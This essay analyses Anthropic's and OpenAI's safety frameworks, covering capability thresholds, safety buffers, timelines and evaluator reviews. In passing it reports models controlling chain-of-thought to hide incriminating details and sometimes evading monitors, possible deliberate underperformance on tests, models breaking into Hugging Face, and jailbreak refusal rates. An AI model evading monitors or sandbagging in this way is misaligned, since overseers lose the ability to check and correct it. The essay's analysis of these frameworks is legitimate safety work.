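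AI does much better when researchers can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten faults in AI models, such as deception. Each fault had a public test. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

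AI seems to be below the first milestone on the AI 2027 ladder but to have some of the skills of the second. No company appears to have a superhuman coder, the first milestone, and OpenAI's agents recently failed most of the complex coding tasks in one area of the company's own research. Yet Opus 5.5 already chooses experiments more efficiently than experts on some tasks, which is a skill of the second milestone, the superhuman researcher. If the two sets of skills keep developing together, the gap between the first two milestones could be much shorter than four human years.

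Jaffe and Sherburn applied their growth rate to the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026. The chance that better research taste alone makes each doubling faster rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the parts of research taste they didn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as quickly. The rejected papers give some reason to doubt this assumption, although stronger models have since replaced the ones used by the agents that wrote them.

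## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's safety rules cover automated AI research, the subject of AI 2027's forecasts, among other abilities. The company published these rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised them eight times since. The policy originally sorted AI models into numbered AI Safety Levels and promised stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic took the idea from biosafety levels, the four grades of precaution that laboratories use with dangerous microbes.

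| Level | Kind of model, as Anthropic described it in 2023 | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poses no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None needed |
| 2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities but adds little to what a search engine offers; includes the leading models of 2023 | Specified |
| 3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act on its own to a limited degree | Specified |
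| 4 and above | Not yet defined | Left open |

Laboratories assign biosafety levels to microbes that already exist and will probably be about as dangerous next year, whereas Anthropic was writing rules for models that nobody had built. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left the upper levels largely undefined because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. It promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, so the tests for level 4 had to exist before the first level 3 model. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards weren't ready.

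This plan depends on two step sizes that Anthropic did not estimate: how long models take to reach the next level, and how long people take to build the safeguards for it.

### Tests at every 4-fold rise and a 6-fold buffer

The 2023 policy included two distances, both measured in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities after every 4-fold increase, and also every three months to catch improvements made after training. It also aimed for a 6-fold safety buffer, with tests designed to give a warning while a model was still 6-fold below the dangerous level. Because the buffer was larger than the testing interval, a model just outside the buffer at one test would still be below the dangerous level at the next, by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5.

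The time this allows depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve 3-fold in a year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. If effective compute grows g-fold each year, a k-fold rise takes 12 × ln k / ln g months. At 9-fold annual growth, a 4-fold rise takes 12 × 1.386 / 2.197, or about 7.6 months.

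| Rise in effective compute | Time at 9-fold a year | Time at 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold, the interval between tests | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6-fold, the whole buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 1.5-fold, the least that could remain at the next test | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

The 81-fold figure is Anthropic's example of progress at twice the rate, with two years of growth (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling the rate halves all the times in the table. These are round numbers for illustration, and real growth is less even because companies start larger training runs at intervals.

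The best evidence on how long safeguards take comes from level 3. Anthropic was already building its level 3 safeguards in mid-October 2024 and activated them about seven months later, in May 2025. In seven months, effective compute rises 3.6-fold at the slower pace, which is within a 6-fold buffer, and 13-fold at the faster pace, which is more than twice the buffer. A buffer set as a multiple of compute therefore gives the least time when progress is fastest. The three-month tests would have helped, but they would have left at least 6.8 months of the buffer at the slower pace and as little as 1.9 months at the faster pace.

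The buffer also required Anthropic to predict the capabilities of a model with six times the effective compute, which Anthropic found it could not do.

### The end of the buffer and of the promise to define the next level

Anthropic dropped the 6-fold figure in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, writing that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to predict the right buffer with confidence. On the same day, it admitted that its latest tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Anthropic was therefore assuming that the next step would resemble the last few, instead of keeping a margin in case it didn't.

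Version 2.0 also lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six but kept the 4-fold rule. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests, and the most recent round had still been three days late.

The next version, in March 2025, dropped the promise to define each level's tests in advance. Anthropic's reason was that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". By then Anthropic used the levels only for sets of safeguards, and a separate list of abilities determined which set a model needed. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives the list as it stood that spring. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and R&D for research and development.

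| Threshold | Ability | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Level 3 |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially helps the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources | Expected to be level 4, not yet specified |
| AI R&D-4 | Does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Level 3 security, plus a written case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
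| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerates the growth of effective compute | At least level 4 security |

The threshold numbers already don't match the security levels, since AI R&D-4 requires level 3 security. A model could also pass a research threshold long before a weapons threshold, or vice versa. Anthropic's levels had assumed that progress follows one dimension, and separating the thresholds was a reasonable correction. But the promise Anthropic gave up was the only part of the policy that forced it to work on level 4 before level 3 arrived, and level 3 arrived less than two months later.

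### Level 3 as a precaution

Anthropic activated the level 3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help an amateur make a weapon, though it had not established that the model could. Under version 2.2, Anthropic treats a model as having passed a threshold if it can't show that the model is far enough below it. The date therefore marks when Anthropic stopped being confident that its models were below the threshold. Claude Opus 4 may not have crossed it, and the actual crossing may have come later.

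Eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees who know the systems well. It argued that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to bypass its restrictions) than through theft. The argument is plausible, but the change also loosened the standard just before Anthropic had to meet it.

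In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that level 3 could easily happen that year or the next, and level 4 anywhere from 2025 to 2028. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he wouldn't be surprised to reach level 3 in 2025. He was right about level 3, and more accurate than most of the carmakers, but he was forecasting a decision that his own company would make.

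Amodei's forecast for level 4 is harder to check because Anthropic never finished defining that level. The closest substitute is AI R&D-5, which required at least level 4 security. In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold that replaced AI R&D-5. If that counts as level 4, it arrived within his four-year range, though a range that wide made the forecast fairly safe.

### The zone of ambiguity

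By early 2026 Anthropic was having the same trouble with its research thresholds. On 10 February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published a completely rewritten policy that no longer included AI R&D-4.

Anthropic said when it announced the rewrite that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Biology was its main example of what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't good evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended.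 If measuring a model takes longer than building its successor, nobody can say which level of a ladder the newest model has reached.

The steps between safeguard levels had also turned out to be very unequal. Anthropic managed level 3 alone and at a reasonable cost. For the levels above, it pointed to a scale of five security levels from RAND, an American research institute. RAND's fourth level roughly corresponds to resisting theft by states. The fifth is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND says it is "currently not possible". A company that had reached level 3 in under two years could not assume level 4 would take about as long, and it might not reach it at all without help from governments.

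For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and separately what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, regular assessments of whether the models behave as intended, and central records of all important AI development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. Security at about RAND's fourth level is only an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic still uses the old level numbers for its existing safeguards, but not for future ones, because it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid".

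Anthropic also dropped the compute-based test interval. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis when a model is significantly more capable than those it has already covered. At 81-fold annual growth, effective compute would rise 9-fold in the six months between two reports, as much as in a whole year at the slower pace. The extra analyses are meant to cover such growth between reports, but they depend on Anthropic's judgement of what counts as significantly more capable.

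### Double the rate of progress

The rewrite left a single threshold for automated research, and Anthropic redefined it twice in the next five months.

| Version | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same idea, with a clarification: overall AI capabilities must improve twice as fast, and doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
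| 3.4, July 2026 | Either AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or progress has doubled or will double, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend points to further acceleration |

The distinction made in April matters because research has diminishing returns, so researchers who get twice as much done may improve capabilities less than twice as fast. AI 2027's multipliers are also speed-ups in progress, so they are closer to Anthropic's measure than the coding uplift that AI 2027's forecasters track is.

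Anthropic revised the definition again in July to deal with a different case. Suppose progress would have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold growth a year because good ideas were getting harder to find, but AI tools kept it at 9-fold. AI would have made progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been (9 = 3 × 3), but no faster than before. Under the July wording this doesn't count, because the slowdown could keep offsetting the help from AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the work of building better AI, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

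To apply the July test, someone has to measure how fast capabilities are improving and estimate how fast they would have improved without AI. They also have to find the fastest progress sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. This baseline depends on how much of past progress they attribute to AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that the acceleration in 2025 had causes other than AI. If so, 2025 belongs in the baseline, and progress has to be faster to count as doubled.

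The estimates that followed were almost exactly at the threshold. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

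A difference between 1.97 and 2 means little when the measurement is this uncertain. METR's own estimate, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the change. If the normal pace is 9-fold growth a year, a pace 1.3 to 3 times as fast means 17-fold to 729-fold growth a year, and the old 6-fold buffer would last 7.5 months at the slow end and 3.3 months at the fast end. The conversion is rough, because METR's public case relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores and not on effective compute. Cotra, who works at METR, read the same findings as showing that the threshold had already been crossed.

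Outsiders can't settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

Anthropic's position changed within days. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law requires companies doing so to describe their risks. In its filing of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened once and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it stated that it had met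 the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of its current models.

Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole. Benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof of a doubling will get it months late. Acting on a forecast can restore some of the lead time that the 6-fold buffer was meant to provide. But the buffer was published, so outsiders could have questioned it, whereas Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

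Meeting the threshold has smaller practical consequences than it would have had under the old policy, which required at least level 4 security for AI R&D-5. Under version 3.4, it commits Anthropic to the plans in its own column, and Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". The policy also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model across the threshold, but it isn't clear how this applies when Anthropic has met the threshold without naming a model that crosses it.

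### The promise to pause

Up to version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 drops that language. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), say this change worried them most because it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They think a pause would have shown the world that a leading company considered the danger serious, and they don't expect the same effect from a report in which Anthropic finds high risk and then justifies going ahead. They also worry that the 11 other companies with similar policies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs.

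Anthropic replies that one company pausing alone could make matters worse, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the company that paused would lose the means to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the policy was more binding.

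The record partly supports him. According to Williams and Freund, the exception in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, a much easier condition to meet. The promise was conditional from the start, but the condition was narrow at first, so people who took the promise as close to binding in 2023 had good reason to. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

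Anthropic keeps a conditional version of the commitment. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model across the automated-research threshold, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise to match its competitors if they all have strong safety measures. Anthropic decides whether either condition holds, and the first may never apply because several companies are at a similar level.

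Anthropic also argues that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The zone of ambiguity makes this worse, because an honest person can read unclear evidence either way. Anthropic declared the research threshold met within nine months of removing most of the consequences of doing so. This fits the argument, but METR's estimates suggest that progress had also sped up by then, and one case isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

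Williams and Freund became more positive as they studied the rewrite. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, because these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why the company goes ahead. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and they argued that it should push harder for regulation if it really considers collective action the answer. Amodei has since moved in that direction. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

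### Safety that depends on limited ability

Outside evaluators increasingly check Anthropic's conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February report had not adequately supported its case on automated research, and called for better leading indicators. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

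Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that estimate for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Material that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

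The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions, and the evaluators did not change their conclusions while Anthropic examined it. A critical finding that gets through such a process probably reflects what the evaluators believed, though it may be wrong about details they could not check.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities holds only until a model gains them, so the argument's value depends on how much more capable the next model is. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. It judged from the broader trend that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By August, Anthropic was using a more powerful model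 internally.

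## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: from High to Critical

OpenAI's safety rules also tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. They have rated each kind of danger separately from the start, while Anthropic first tried a single series of levels before doing the same. The first version of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), published on 18 December 2023, rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously.

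OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. The company also planned to repeat its tests whenever effective compute doubled. At the 9-fold annual growth in Anthropic's example, effective compute doubles every 3.8 months, so OpenAI would have tested twice as often as Anthropic did under its 4-fold rule.

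The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical, and no doubling rule. An ability is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. Persuasion is no longer a category, and each of the other three has its own definitions of High and Critical. A zero-day exploit, in the first row, is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

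| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | With no human help, it develops working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
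| Biology and chemistry | It gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering itself through laboratory equipment |
| AI self-improvement | It helps OpenAI as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024 | It fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 |

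The step from High to Critical is different in each category. In cybersecurity, the model does the same kind of work against better-protected targets and with less guidance. In biology, the step goes from helping a novice make a known threat to helping an expert make a new one, so a model could meet the Critical definition without becoming any more useful to novices. In self-improvement, the step goes from a good assistant to an automated laboratory, which covers AI 2027's first two milestones, the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher.

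The size of a step also depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help in biology against the tools available in 2021, but its help in research against how researchers worked in 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointed out that if research also had a 2021 baseline, the models of April 2025 would already have been very close to High.

### What OpenAI had specified for Critical

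A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release and protection against theft while it is in development. For a Critical model, OpenAI must also have safeguards against severe harm during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An appendix describes possible safeguards for High in some detail. For Critical, the framework gives only an instruction, repeated in all three categories, to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards.

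OpenAI had no Critical models in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model". This plan, like Anthropic's promise to define level 4 later, would work only if reaching the next level took longer than writing the rules for it.

A forum post from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, lists the missing response to Critical among the framework's important gaps and also criticises the lack of a safety buffer. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later get more out of the same model with better software or prompting. A score just under a threshold therefore doesn't show that the model is below it. OpenAI promised to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, but it didn't say how far ahead it would look.

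The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and still protect its own model better than the rival does. Anthropic's policy had a similar exception. Under both, how long a safeguard applies depends partly on how quickly competitors reach the same level.

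### The dates in each category

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It first did so in cybersecurity in February 2026, with the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. A month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

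| Model | Release | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Below High | High | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Critical | High | Below High |
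| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Critical | High | High |

Cybersecurity went from High to Critical in just under seven months. Biology has been at High for more than 16 months without reaching Critical. Self-improvement reached High on 17 November 2026, so it has had little time to reach Critical. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at that level that it was deploying externally, so an internal model may have reached it earlier.

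The record in biology would have been a poor guide to how quickly cybersecurity would move from High to Critical. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, biology had been at High for almost seven months, and no OpenAI model had reached Critical. Someone who expected cybersecurity to follow the same pattern would have planned for the step to take more than seven months, which would have been too long.

Recent tests in biology don't suggest that Critical is imminent. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and reported mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change" (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's own results similarly, with slightly lower scores on the tests for High and a little progress on those for Critical. He doubts that the model deserves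 a Critical rating in biology but isn't confident, partly because models may deliberately underperform when they recognise a test.

The difference is probably due to how quickly results can be checked in each field. A computer can check in seconds whether an exploit gives the attacker control of a program, so developers can train and test a model on thousands of attempts. A new pathogen has to be tested in a laboratory, which slows down both the model's progress and the evaluation of its abilities. A missing Critical rating is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability in biology than in cybersecurity.

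OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper alternative to GPT-6 Astra, only High in cybersecurity. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, reached Critical on 17 November, less than 11 weeks after Astra's release. Safeguards designed for one expensive model therefore soon had to work for a cheaper one as well.

### Four weeks from first doubt to release

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It gave its first warning about the model the next day. It confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later, on 1 September, and released the model on 3 September.

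OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because some of those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

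The results are impressive, but the published examples cover a narrow range of software, while the definition calls for exploits in "many" critical systems. OpenAI's rules let it make an overall judgement from all the evidence, including evidence it doesn't publish. Outsiders could see that Astra was much better than its predecessor, but they couldn't tell exactly where OpenAI had set the threshold.

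Once it had doubts about Astra, OpenAI paused all internal work with the model where that work did not meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 18 August, a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to the new environments, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

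Some of the delays had causes other than the rating. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. It then kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, when it restarted the run under the new rules. That run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI resumed work on the next models four days before it confirmed that the current one was Critical. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

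Monitoring is probably the largest continuing burden. OpenAI had monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, but not every training run in which a model used tools. From August, it required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or testing, and for every use of Astra with tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. After a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

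The Critical rating describes the underlying Astra model, but most of the public gets a version that refuses much of the dangerous work. In OpenAI's tests of writing proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that show a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved security specialists. Protection against misuse therefore depends on how reliably the public version refuses. On OpenAI's collection of attempts to get around the refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once, and the remaining defence is a set of monitors outside the model.

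One of those monitors, which reads the chain of thought that a model writes out before it acts, became less reliable at the same time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what this reasoning shows and less likely to include incriminating details. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. Even so, a plan that assigns fixed safeguards to a level assumes that they will still work when a model reaches that level, and Astra's added ability weakened one of them.

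### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

On a strict reading of the framework, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had set a standard for Critical safeguards, but it did not. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would "slow down development", and the company wrote of continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

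OpenAI has a reasonable defence. In early August it had not established that Astra was Critical, and the instruction to halt applied only until it had specified the safeguards, which it did that month. It also acted before it had proof, although the framework has no explicit rule that a model counts as Critical when OpenAI can't rule it out. But OpenAI wrote the standard when it already had the model and wanted to release it, and the purpose of writing a rule in advance is to avoid deciding under those conditions.

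On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting it because models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated back to 2023. The new version does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, although OpenAI has proposed thresholds that developers would share. In November, OpenAI rated the GPT-6.2 models on the existing scale. The next day it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it contains and monitors models from training to release but is not a new edition of the framework.

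Four weeks is much shorter than the seven months or more that Anthropic needed for its level 3 safeguards. OpenAI could move faster because it was extending a system it had strengthened with every release since February. But the short interval left little time to find mistakes. When SecureBio later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, an early variant without its outer filters rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening, which earlier models had refused. OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio had received access only 22 days before the release.

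### Evidence from simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models from several developers on simulated company networks, which measures progress without relying on OpenAI's definitions. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that both models had broken into the institute's most difficult network in every run they completed.

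The hardest network had no deliberate way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

Eight months passed between the two announcements, but the step took less time. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by early September, five months after Mythos Preview's success. GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight weeks before Astra, never succeeded. OpenAI rated Sol High and Astra Critical, and the institute considers its own results consistent with the Critical rating.

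The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The models ran without safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Alert security staff might have stopped them. These conditions make the result a poor estimate of the danger to any particular company, but they explain less of the difference between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol also faced no active defenders and still failed.

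### What people had forecast

OpenAI gave good short-term warning before its models reached High in cybersecurity. In December 2025 it published scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 had scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* announced that the company was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels". The first model to do so arrived two months later. OpenAI had also given warning in biology, describing its preparations in June 2025 and reaching High in July.

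Neither warning included a probability or a date, so their accuracy as forecasts is hard to judge. They do show that a company whose scores are rising quickly can anticipate reaching a threshold a month or two ahead. The public warning about Critical in cybersecurity came on 7 August, less than four weeks before the release.

In April 2025, Mowshowitz rightly worried about how quickly models would go from High to Critical in cybersecurity. He thought OpenAI was paying too little attention to Critical because it seemed far away, and he was "not at all confident" that it was. He gave no date either, but a planner who took his concern seriously would have written the Critical safeguards first.

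OpenAI aims to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would come close to OpenAI's definition of Critical for self-improvement, so the goal is in effect a forecast of when that tier will be reached. If OpenAI succeeds on time, the step from High to Critical will have taken at most 16 months.

The alternative test for that level, new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, is likely to detect the speedup late. OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks, and the pace must hold for several months. Mowshowitz calculated that a company would go through at least three generations before it knew it had crossed the threshold, and probably more, since each new model could speed up work on the next. AI 2027 similarly estimates that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive only about four months after research reaches five times its normal speed,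 so it might already exist by the time the fast pace had lasted long enough to meet the test.

### The missing lower levels

OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". No safeguard depended on whether a model was low or medium, since OpenAI could release models at either level. Mowshowitz accepted that this was arguable. Every model was at least low, and by 2025 any good model was at least medium.

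He was still sorry to see them go. The four levels had given him a scale, which he numbered from 0.0 for no danger to 4.0 for Critical, and a chart of where each model stood in each category. An ordinal scale doesn't justify decimals, but his point doesn't depend on them. When a category rises from Low to Medium, people can see that its risk is increasing while they still have time to prepare.

The ratings from that period offer a small test of how useful the warning would have been. The reasoning model o1-preview reached medium for weapons of mass destruction in September 2024, and OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, reached medium for cybersecurity in February 2025. OpenAI's models then took ten months to reach High in biology and twelve in cybersecurity. The comparison is rough because OpenAI tightened the biology thresholds between the two versions of the framework, though Mowshowitz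 found the cybersecurity thresholds essentially unchanged. The medium ratings came well before High in both cases, but they would have suggested that biology was moving slightly faster, even though cybersecurity was the first to reach Critical.

Restoring the lower levels would not have helped in 2026. From February to July, OpenAI's leading models, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol, all had the same cybersecurity rating while their abilities kept improving. A graded warning would have been most useful between High and Critical, but neither version of the framework had a level there. Test scores could have provided that warning until August, when Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench and OpenAI had to build a new test.

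## Setting thresholds when the size of the next step is unknown

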